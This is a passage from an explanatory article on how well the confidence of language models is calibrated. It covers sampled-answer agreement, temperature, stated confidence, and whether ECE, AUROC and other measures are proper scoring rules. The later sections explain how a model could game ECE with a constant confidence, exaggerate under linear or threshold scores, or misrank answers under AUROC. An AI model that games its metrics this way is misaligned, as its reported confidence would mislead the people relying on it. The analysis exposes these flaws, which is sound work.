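A second experiment tested the condition itself. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained them to produce the model's final answers to GSM8K questions immediately, in the same proportions as the original model. This training uses the model's own answers and doesn't require correct ones. The original model was well calibrated where the added weights reproduced the proportions closely. The weights reproduced them least closely for chain-of-thought answers and for full-sentence answers from the smallest model, which were also poorly calibrated. These results support the proposed mechanism, but they cover only one dataset and one model family.

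### What reasoning and post-training change

Chain of thought breaks the condition because the model usually can't predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. The theory doesn't predict whether the shares will then overstate or understate how often the answers are right. In the GSM8K tests, different reasoning attempts often led to different mistakes, while the correct attempts agreed, so the leading answer might have only 60% of the samples and still be right almost every time.

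Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, can undermine an earlier step of the argument by replacing the log score with another objective. Suppose a model's most common answer is right on 70% of similar questions and its second most common answer is right on the other 30%. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is 0.7s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.3 + 0.4s, where s is the share of samples with the most common answer. This is highest at s = 1, so training pushes the share towards 100%, even though that answer is still right on only 70% of the questions.

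Not all post-training worsens calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and that fine-tuned version after further training on preferences between pairs of answers (direct preference optimization). The first two, both trained with the log score, were better calibrated than the third. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that, across six models, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but ECE by 13.1%. Formatting the prompt as a chat added another 2.74% to ECE.

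### Temperature can make a model look certain

Cluster shares also depend on the sampling temperature T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T before renormalizing. If a single token decided between the three Australian cities, the shares would change like this:

| Temperature | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
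| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

Canberra leads at every temperature, so the accuracy of the leading answer does not change. An operator can make the model look almost certain by lowering the temperature. At temperatures near zero, nearly every leading share is 1, so the ECE is close to the model's error rate.

When a meaning can be worded in several ways, lowering the temperature can change which meaning is sampled most often, because a low temperature favours the likeliest string, not the likeliest meaning. Suppose that at temperature 1 one meaning has two wordings with probability 0.3 each, and another has a single wording with probability 0.4. The first meaning is then the more likely, with a total probability of 0.6. At temperature 0.2 the second is more likely, with probability 0.68.

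Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, measured how temperature affects these shares in an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast events. They sampled ten answers to each of 296 questions at each of ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2. As the temperature rose, the average share of the leading answer fell from 66% to 30%, but the accuracy of individual answers stayed near 37% until the temperature passed about 1.6. *HACK* (2025) similarly found more wrong answers with low semantic entropy at temperature 0.5 than at 1. A share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the temperature. The theory applies only at temperature 1, where the model samples from the same distribution that was scored in pretraining.

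### Fitting the temperature

Because the shares depend on temperature, adjusting it can also repair miscalibrated shares. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) proposed choosing the temperature from data instead of by convention. Their fuller study, *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), fits one temperature for each model and dataset, using about 60,000 questions with reference answers. The fitting adjusts the probabilities of the reference answers' tokens. The researchers then sample ten answers at the fitted temperature, group them by meaning and check the shares on 2,000 new questions.

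They tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table gives the calibration error of the cluster shares, measured with a variant of ECE whose bins all hold the same number of answers. The fixed temperatures, 0.5 and 1, are those Kuhn et al. and Farquhar et al. used for semantic entropy.

| Dataset | Model | Error at the two fixed temperatures | Error at the fitted temperature |
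|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama | 0.158 and 0.356 | 0.057 |
| Natural Questions | Qwen | 0.319 and 0.487 | 0.155 |
| Natural Questions | Ministral | 0.087 and 0.300 | 0.055 |
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.070 and 0.184 | 0.049 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen | 0.165 and 0.308 | 0.080 |
| TriviaQA | Ministral | 0.062 and 0.175 | 0.064 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 0.042 and 0.047 | 0.049 |
| SQuAD | Qwen | 0.050 and 0.051 | 0.058 |

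The gains are large on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and smaller on TriviaQA. On SQuAD, where a supplied passage contains the answer, the models were right about 95% of the time and already well calibrated, so calibration had little room to improve. Fitting still improved discrimination on SQuAD, raising the AUROC of Qwen's semantic entropy from 0.666 at the better fixed temperature to 0.780.

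A method that chooses a separate temperature for every token did worse, with an error of 0.149 for Llama on Natural Questions. Lamb and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on filler words, which a single temperature can't adjust separately.

One temperature still can't correct every error. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.999 and the right one 0.001, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the wrong answer's share only to 0.97. The method also requires labelled questions like those the model will face. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) instead changes the answer distribution itself through training.

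### Commercial and reasoning models

Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question from five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On SimpleQA, Claude's most common answer had an average share of 83.5% but was right only 48% of the time. Across all models and datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.17, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on SimpleQA, to 0.67, for Mistral Large on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. A 70% share from one of these models therefore does not mean a 70% chance of being right.

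Reasoning does not necessarily make this overconfidence worse. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that reasoning made agreement among sampled answers better calibrated in all 16 comparisons. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed answers from GPT-4.1 models, collected by students in a graduate course. On AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, prompting GPT-4.1 mini to reason step by step raised the leading answer's average share from 0.58 to 0.61 and its accuracy from 0.36 to 0.44. The gap between them narrowed from 0.22 to 0.17.

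These results fit with the finding that base models are underconfident when they reason. In both cases, reasoning seems to raise accuracy more than it raises agreement among the sampled answers. That makes a calibrated base model underconfident, but brings an overconfident assistant closer to calibration.

However, the errors that remain after reasoning are harder to spot. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using the same weights. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, reasoning raised the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem agreed from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model. Across all datasets, reasoning also cut by a factor of 2.7 the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found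 that agreement between samples from GPT-OSS-20B separated right answers from wrong ones less well after long reasoning than after short answers.

Reasoning also doesn't always make the final answer hard to predict. Sarfati and colleagues forced a 32-billion-parameter forecasting model to answer without reasoning. On 67% of questions, it gave the same answer it most often reached with reasoning. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time. This model's miscalibration is more likely to come from its training objective than from an inability to predict its own answers.

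Because base models are better calibrated, some researchers have used a model's base version to assign confidence to the post-trained version's answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested this on Qwen3 reasoning models, and it worked worse than the reasoning models' own answer shares on every dataset.

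## How good are the probabilities that models state in words?

Sampling ten or fifty answers is slow and expensive, so many developers ask the model how sure it is. This stated confidence takes a few extra tokens and doesn't require access to token probabilities. The Brier and log scores apply to it directly because it is a number attached to one answer. But the argument that pretraining can calibrate the shares of sampled answers does not apply to a number the model writes after answering.

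### Ways of asking

Studies use five main formats:

| Format | What the model is asked for | Example for the capital of Australia | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage with the answer | An answer and a confidence from 0 to 100% | Canberra, 90% | 1 |
| Percentage in a second turn | A confidence in the answer it has already given | 85% | 2 |
| Confidence phrase | A choice from a fixed scale of phrases | "High" | 1 or 2 |
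| Several guesses | A few answers with a probability for each | Canberra 80%, Sydney 15%, Melbourne 5% | 1 |
| P(True) | Whether a given answer is true or false | Probability of the token "True": 0.8 | 2 |

P(True) is the only format in which the evaluator ignores what the model writes and instead reads the probability of "True" as the next token, which requires access to token probabilities. A phrase has no numerical value until someone assigns one. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* assigns evenly spaced values to seven phrases, including 0.83 for "high" and 1 for "very high". A wrong answer marked "very high" would then get a log score of minus infinity, even though the phrase does not express certainty.

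### Early findings

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of confidence in conversations, summarizes the earlier paper as finding that large models were fairly well calibrated on many single-turn tasks. Also in 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words.

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) found that chatbots' stated confidence was better calibrated than their token probabilities, which post-training had distorted. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2024) compared many ways of asking models for their confidence and found that they were usually overconfident, possibly because they imitate how people talk about confidence. More capable models tended to do better.

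### Overconfidence depends on difficulty

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, under a preregistered analysis plan. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test, of which they got 58.6% right. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where the models did best, all but the smallest were underconfident.

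Four of the six question sets were multiple choice or true/false, and in a fifth, models rated answers supplied to them. Models produced their own answers only in LifeEval, which the researchers designed. Given a person's sex and minimum age, the model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability for any guess, so the researchers could compare it with the probability the model stated.

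For the 1-year range, models stated 34.2% on average, but the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5% when it was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the true probability, but by too little. By the earlier formula, misreporting adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier penalty, so the average gap alone adds at least 0.246² ≈ 0.06 on the hard 1-year version and 0.115² ≈ 0.01 on the easy 20-year version. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. A single figure for a model's overconfidence therefore depends heavily on which questions the evaluator chose.

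Scale AI found that OpenAI's reasoning models also stated lower confidence on Humanity's Last Exam than on the much easier GSM8K, where o3 was underconfident. Humanity's Last Exam mixes short-answer and multiple-choice questions. Scale Labs publishes the exam's leaderboard and uses the models' stated confidence to compute a root-mean-square calibration error. This resembles ECE but squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so large gaps count for more.

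The wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam* gives leaderboard figures from 18 February 2026. The last column below adds the approximate error each model would have had if it had claimed 100% confidence every time:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always 100% confident (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 45.9 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4 | 46 | 66 |
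| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 76 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.7 | 83 | 94 |

Gemini's calibration error looks similar to Claude's and GPT-5 Pro's, but mostly because Gemini answered more questions correctly. Its error is close to what it would have been if Gemini had claimed to be certain of every answer. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from errors in the test, since an outside review suggested that around 30% of the reference answers in text-only chemistry and biology could be wrong.

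Multiple-choice results can look very different. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 questions with four options each. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the best Brier score, 0.103. Five models did worse than the 0.1875 they would have scored by guessing at random with 25% confidence.

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six labs as question-answering agents, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the study's clean condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried. Across the models tested, 72% of wrong answers came with a confidence of 80% or above. This is weaker evidence of miscalibration than a gap between confidence and accuracy, because a perfectly calibrated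 model can also make most of its errors at high confidence. For example, if it gave 900 answers at 90% and 100 answers at 30%, it would make 90 errors at high confidence and 70 at low, so 56% of its errors would be confident ones.

A model can also estimate its chances before attempting a problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of resolving, then assign each a probability of success. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the remaining 87. Its probabilities had an AUROC of 0.714, so its stated confidence was somewhat informative even on open research problems, and even though the selection had excluded those it rated as unlikely.

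### Clustering at high, round numbers

In LifeEval, chat models gave a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of their reports, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. The reasoning models' confidence also correlated more strongly with the true probability (0.94 against 0.48). Rounding to the nearest 5% does little harm by itself, since it changes a probability by at most 2.5 percentage points. It matters more when nearly all the reports fall on the same few high values.

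In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three reasoning models on open mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5, and stated confidence clustered at high values even for wrong answers. Across eight other benchmarks, mostly open questions with short answers, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.47 and an AUROC of 0.66.

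The clustering mostly remains after training with a calibration reward, because a model can learn only from the confidence values it tries. The researchers show that the training signal for a value equals the probability of stating it, multiplied by how much its reward exceeds the average. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 0.95 in 98% of its attempts and 0.30 in the other 2%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.63 for stating 0.95 and 0.21 for stating 0.30, with an average of 0.62 across all attempts. The signal towards the calibrated value, 0.30, is therefore 0.02 × (0.62 − 0.21) ≈ 0.008. If the model stated each value half the time, the signal would be 0.11, about thirteen times as strong.

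Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidence values before any such training. The target for each response is the average of the model's success rate on the question and the response's own correctness (1 or 0). If 60% of the samples are right, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, so the average target is still 0.6. The fine-tuning alone cut Qwen3-8B's ECE from 0.34 to 0.14 on mathematics and raised its AUROC from 0.72 to 0.80. On the other benchmarks, which had unfamiliar kinds of questions, the model became less overconfident (ECE fell from 0.47 to 0.25) without getting better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones (AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61).

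Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach the small model Gemma 3 4B to state in one call a confidence that would otherwise require sampling ten answers. The training target depended on how many of the ten were correct and ranged from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Before training, 97.7% of the model's confidence reports on open TriviaQA questions were at the top of the scale, so most comparisons between right and wrong answers were ties and the AUROC was only 0.554.

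The preregistered experiment failed. It kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, which left almost no examples of low confidence, and AUROC fell to 0.509. Cacioli then departed from the preregistered plan and repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 from the entropy of the first token's probabilities. But the model now gave nearly every answer a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Answers it gave 5% were right 22.3% of the time and those it gave 95% were right 77.1% of the time, for an ECE of about 0.18. Its accuracy also dropped from 57.2% to 49.7%.

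Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for a score based on the ten samples. This is not a fair target for stated confidence, because the score counts how many samples are correct, which requires the answer key. A user could observe only how much the samples agree.

### Sensitivity to the prompt

The wording of a request, and even where an answer appears, can change the probability a model states. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* tested six openly available models in base and instruction-tuned versions. The researchers placed an answer in either the model's own previous message or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. In the main experiment, they did this for all four options of multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and they repeated the experiment on a version of MMLU without options.

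The table averages the results over the six models. The last two columns show how many percentage points of confidence the instruction-tuned models added when the answer appeared as their own:

| Format | ECE, base models | ECE, tuned models in a chat | Added confidence, multiple choice | Added confidence, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 | 15.8 | 7.5 |
| Percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 | 18.1 | 16.5 |
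| Phrase | 0.34 | 0.50 | 26.8 | 19.6 |

The ECE values, which come from the multiple-choice experiment, are high partly because three of every four rated answers were wrong. By this measure, P(True) was still better calibrated than either kind of stated confidence. Exactly one of the four options is correct, so their confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the format, they added up to 198–315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135–243% when they appeared as the user's. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias on multiple-choice questions, adding 8 to 22 points.

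One recommendation is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it. This reduced both ECE and the Brier score, but both improve whenever an overconfident model lowers all its numbers, so the result does not show that the model became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The percentage prompts also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other, which may explain part of the reduction.

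During a conversation, a model's stated confidence and its P(True) can disagree about the same answer. In *Not One Belief*, P(True) changed mainly when the user contradicted the answer, and barely moved when the user repeated the question or agreed. Stated confidence changed in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, but with the length of the conversation rather than the evidence.

Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, looked for phrases in a model's reasoning that go with high confidence. They ran seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions and measured confidence mainly as the probability of the chosen option's letter after the reasoning, not as a stated number. A regression linked higher confidence to phrases such as "answer wait let", which seem to express doubt. They found similar phrases when they used P(True) on open-ended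 tasks, including mathematics, translation and summarization, and the regression weights for these tasks correlated with the multiple-choice results at 0.54 to 0.73.

To test whether the phrases cause confidence, the researchers told models to avoid the five most influential ones. ECE fell in six of seven models, in one case from 0.415 to 0.334. However, telling models to use those phrases more often also lowered ECE in five of the seven. Both instructions also changed accuracy, sometimes by a lot. The experiment shows that prompts about wording can alter calibration, but it is weak evidence that these phrases cause overconfidence.

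### Stated confidence against sampling agreement

Wang and colleagues, whose tests of five commercial models appeared above, measured stated confidence on the same open-ended responses as agreement. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence first and of agreement second:

| Model | SimpleQA | PopQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.52 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.26 | 0.68 / 0.45 |
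| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.20 / 0.35 | 0.28 / 0.39 | 0.46 / 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.38 / 0.17 | 0.46 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.43 / 0.30 | 0.73 / 0.58 |
| Mistral Large | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.472 / 0.474 | 0.81 / 0.67 |

Agreement was better calibrated than stated confidence in 12 of 15 cases. Two of the three exceptions are Claude's results on SimpleQA and PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. On these questions, Claude often repeated the same wrong answer but stated a more moderate confidence in it. The comparison somewhat disadvantages stated confidence, because the researchers counted every response without a readable number as 100%. They also averaged the stated numbers over all 50 samples, so both methods required 50 calls per question, plus the calls to group the answers by meaning.

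*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* varied the number of calls and compared how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones. Most of its 17 tasks were multiple choice, but GSM8K and AIME require the model to write a number. The table gives the average AUROC of three openly available reasoning models on these two tasks:

| Model calls | Signal | GSM8K | AIME |
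|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stated confidence | 0.687 | 0.664 |
| 2 | Agreement | 0.633 | 0.826 |
| 2 | Both combined | 0.777 | 0.895 |
| 8 | Stated confidence | 0.775 | 0.817 |
| 8 | Agreement | 0.707 | 0.900 |
| 8 | Both combined | 0.824 | 0.941 |

The combined score is the average of two numbers, the share of samples that gave the leading answer and the mean confidence stated in those samples. If two samples both give Canberra, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is (1 + 0.85) / 2 ≈ 0.93. If only the first gives Canberra and that answer wins the random tie-break, the score is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70. Two samples can only agree or disagree, so agreement alone produces many ties, which the stated confidences help to break. With two calls, the combined score did about as well as the better of the two signals alone did with eight. The AIME figures are less certain because they come from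 only 60 questions.

The same study compared six ways of asking a model for its confidence. On mathematics, their average AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.74. A plain request scored 0.73, close to the best method, which needed another call to check the full reasoning. Elaborate instructions to reflect on uncertainty did worse than the plain request on these tasks.

Some models do not reliably state a number. Ding asked GPT-4.1 mini for ten confidence ratings per question and could read them on only 3 of 50 AIME problems, where they were nearly constant at about 0.92. On 50 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, agreement among sampled answers had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the averaged ratings and 0.19 for P(True), but the sample was too small to rank the three methods. Scale AI considers resampling prohibitively expensive on hard reasoning problems, which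 leaves many users with stated confidence despite its weaker calibration.

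## Which common measures are proper scoring rules?

Most of the results so far are ECE or AUROC values, and neither is a proper scoring rule. To test a measure, we fix the model's answer, which the answer matcher will accept with probability p, and vary only the reported confidence q. The measure is strictly proper if only q = p gives the best expected result, proper if q = p ties for best, and improper if some other report does better. The incentives can change when the answer can also vary.

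| Measure | Best report when the true probability is p | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | Only p | Strictly proper |
| Log score | Only p | Strictly proper |
| Spherical score | Only p | Strictly proper |
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | Anything on the same side of 0.5 as p | Proper, but not strictly |
| Linear score (+q if right, −q if wrong) | 1 if p is above 0.5, 0 if it is below | Improper |
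| ECE | Often the same number for every answer | Improper |
| AUROC | Usually anything that ranks the answers correctly | Cannot elicit probabilities |
| Semantic entropy | None, because it does not use the outcome | Not a scoring rule |

ECE and AUROC are computed over many answers at once, so each counts as proper if reporting every probability honestly gives the best expected result. The table omits coverage because it evaluates sets of answers rather than probabilities.

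The Brier and log scores passed this test in the derivations above. Damani and colleagues also list the spherical score, which pays q/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a right answer and (1 − q)/√(q² + (1 − q)²) for a wrong one. Its expected value is

[pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / √(q² + (1 − q)²).

This is the length of the arrow (p, 1 − p) measured along the direction of the arrow (q, 1 − q). It is greatest when the two arrows point the same way, which happens only at q = p.

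### ECE rewards pooling

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half of its questions and a 30% chance on the other half, so that its overall accuracy is 60%. With unlimited questions, three ways of reporting confidence give these results:

| Reports | ECE | Brier penalty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Constant: 0.6 every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
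| Honest reports squared: 0.81 and 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.81 |

Honest reporting has a Brier penalty of 0.15, the average of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Reporting 0.6 for every answer raises the penalty to 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, but ECE is zero in both cases. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that a model can generally game ECE by reporting its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

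On a finite test, the constant report can even get a lower ECE than honest reports. With 50 questions of each kind, honest reports have an average ECE of about 0.04 and the constant report about 0.03. The observed accuracy in each group differs from its true value by chance. Honest reports put the two groups in separate bins, and ECE takes the absolute gap in each bin, so accuracy above its true value in one group cannot offset accuracy below it in the other. The constant report puts all 100 answers in one bin, where these differences can partly cancel.

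The effect is much larger when the honest probabilities all differ. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) considers true probabilities spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. If ECE groups only identical reports, every honest report has its own bin, where the observed accuracy is either 0 or 1. The gap between report and accuracy is then at least 1/3 for every answer, regardless of the size of the test. Reporting 0.5 for every answer gives an ECE that shrinks towards zero as the test grows. Even a slightly miscalibrated constant, such as 0.51, gets a better ECE than honest reports.

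Hartline and colleagues also prove that replacing every report with the average report never increases ECE, whatever the outcomes. In the table of ten answers in the first section, the average confidence is 0.64 and the accuracy is 0.5, so the constant report has an ECE of 0.14. The original reports also had an ECE of 0.14, because confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin and averaging had no opposite gaps to cancel. If some bins had been overconfident and others underconfident, the constant report would have had a lower ECE than the original reports.

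Wider bins reduce the problem but don't remove it. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* that with n answers spread over m bins, honest reports have a sampling error of order √(m/n), compared with √(1/n) for a constant report. The number of bins can therefore affect which model looks better. When they compared versions of an image classifier, switching from 2,000 bins to 5 reversed the relationship between calibration error and predictive quality.

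Both groups of researchers repair ECE by changing how it combines the gaps. For reports q_i and outcomes y_i (1 or 0), their squared version is

(1/n²) Σ_bins (Σ_i (q_i − y_i))²,

where the inner sum covers the answers in one bin. If the outcomes are independent, its expected value is

(1/n²) Σ_bins (Σ_i (q_i − p_i))² + (1/n²) Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i).

Honest reports make the first term zero. The second term is sampling noise, which is the same no matter how the reports fall into bins, so pooling them brings no advantage.

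Hartline and colleagues' preferred version uses two bins and averages the error over every possible boundary between them. For 100 questions drawn at random from the two kinds above, the expected error is 0.0015 for honest reports and 0.0024 for constant reports. Both errors approach zero as the number of questions grows, because both forecasters are calibrated. This version removes the incentive to misreport, but it doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

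It also assumes that the model reports all its confidences before learning any outcomes. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) proves that when forecasts and outcomes alternate, no calibration measure can be exactly truthful while also detecting miscalibration and approaching zero for calibrated forecasts.

ECE is still useful as a diagnostic. *JUCAL* (2026) criticizes it for rewarding uninformative models but accepts that a very high value indicates inaccurate uncertainty estimates. A low value is harder to interpret without the Brier score or AUROC.

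### AUROC measures only the order

Squaring the honest confidences in the example keeps their order, so the AUROC stays at 0.81, but the Brier penalty rises from 0.15 to 0.18. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) points out that any strictly increasing transformation leaves AUROC unchanged. Training a model only to maximize AUROC therefore does not reward it for reporting 0.9 rather than 0.81 or 0.31.

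AUROC might still be expected to reward an honest ranking. Byrne (2015), in *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts*, proves that it does if the outcomes are independent, or if the forecaster knows in advance how many will be positive. Otherwise it can fail. In Byrne's counterexample, applied here to four answers, there are three possibilities:

| Which answers are right | Probability | AUROC, honest ranking | AUROC, third answer moved to the top |
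|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Only the third | 7/16 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Only the fourth | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.646 | 0.688 |

The first two answers are each right with probability 1/2 and the third with probability 7/16, so an honest ranking puts the third last. But moving it to the top raises the expected AUROC, because AUROC divides by the number of right–wrong pairs, which gives an answer more weight when it is the only right one. Byrne calls the example contrived, but outcomes in a real test can depend on one another, such as when several questions rely on the same fact.

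### Thresholds and linear scores

Accuracy at a threshold treats confidence as a yes-or-no prediction. With a threshold of 0.5, the model earns a point if it reports at least 0.5 for a right answer or less than 0.5 for a wrong one. If an answer is right with probability p = 0.7, reports of 0.51, 0.7 and 1 all earn 0.7 points on average, and any report below 0.5 earns 0.3. An honest report therefore earns the highest average score, but an exaggerated one can earn the same. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) finds that accuracy is not strictly proper.

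Moving the threshold can make the measure improper. With a threshold of 0.8 and the same rewards, a model with p = 0.7 earns an average of 0.3 points for an honest report and 0.7 for claiming 0.8, so it should exaggerate. The rewards and penalties have to match the threshold. In the earlier referral example, the penalty was 10 for a wrong answer and 2 for a referral, which makes 0.8 the right threshold. A model with p = 0.7 would then have an average penalty of 3 if it claimed enough confidence to answer, but only 2 if it reported honestly.

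A linear score seems a natural way to reward confidence in right answers and punish it in wrong ones. It pays +q if the answer is right and −q if it is wrong, so the expected payment is

pq − (1 − p)q = (2p − 1)q.

The expected score, (2p − 1)q, is linear in q, so it is highest at one end of the range. For p = 0.7, an honest report earns 0.28 and a report of 1 earns 0.40. For p = 0.4, an honest report loses 0.08 and a report of 0 loses nothing. To maximize its expected score, the model should report 1 whenever it is more likely right than wrong, and 0 otherwise. Penalizing the absolute difference between confidence and outcome has the same effect, because the expected penalty, p + (1 − 2p)q, is also linear in q.

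*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) mistakenly describes a linear rule as strictly proper. In its method, a language model plays 50 rounds of a game in which it answers a four-option question, states its confidence q and receives a score. The transcript then goes into the prompt before each new question, followed by an instruction to think step by step. The main version of the game gives log₂(4q) for a right answer and log₂(4(1 − q)/3) for a wrong one. This rule is strictly proper because its scores differ from the log score only in the base of the logarithm and by added constants.

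For comparison, the researchers also tried a symmetric rule that pays q − 1/k for a right answer and −(q − 1/k) for a wrong one, where k is the number of options. They write that it "keeps strict properness". Its expected value is

p(q − 1/k) − (1 − p)(q − 1/k) = (2p − 1)(q − 1/k),

which is again linear in q. The game allows confidences from 0.25 to 0.99. With k = 4 and p = 0.7, an honest report earns 0.18 and a report of 0.99 earns 0.30.

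The two rules nonetheless gave similar results. On two models and two datasets, the log rule's average advantage was only 0.011 in ECE and 0.007 in Brier score. Fang and colleagues conclude that their method works with either proper rule. But one of the rules is improper, so a better explanation may be that the models were not maximizing their expected score. The transcript also lists the model's accuracy and average confidence and labels the model overconfident when it is, which is information a model can use whatever the scoring rule.

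Across four models and three datasets, the full method lowered average ECE from 0.311 to 0.130. Most of the drop came from the instruction to think step by step, which lowered ECE to 0.166 on its own, while the game alone lowered it to 0.279. Adding the game to step-by-step reasoning lowered AUROC slightly, from 0.692 to 0.677.

### Where entropy comes from

Semantic entropy is not a scoring rule. A scoring rule depends on both a report and an outcome, but semantic entropy is calculated only from the sampled answers, so it is the same whichever answer is right. The AUROC values reported for it come from a separate step that compares the entropy with the outcomes.

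Entropies are still closely related to proper scores. Gruber (2025), in *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, sets out the standard connection: each proper score has an associated entropy, the expected penalty that remains when the forecast is exactly right. For a single confidence, the Brier score leaves p(1 − p), the second term in the earlier derivation. For a distribution over several answers, different scores leave different entropies. The last column uses the shares from the Australian example (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1):

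| Score | Expected penalty of a correct forecast | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −Σ p ln p (Shannon entropy) | 0.90 |
| Brier score summed over the answers | 1 − Σ p² (Gini index) | 0.54 |
| Zero-one score | 1 − the largest p | 0.40 |

The zero-one score is 0 if the forecast's most likely answer occurs and 1 otherwise. It is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on which answer the forecast gives the highest probability.

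Semantic entropy is therefore the log penalty we would expect if the model's distribution over meanings were correct. If a model always answers "Sydney" and that answer is wrong, its semantic entropy is zero but its actual log penalty is infinite.

The log score is also more practical for text. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* notes that it is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability of what occurred. The Brier score for a distribution over strings would require the probability of every possible string.

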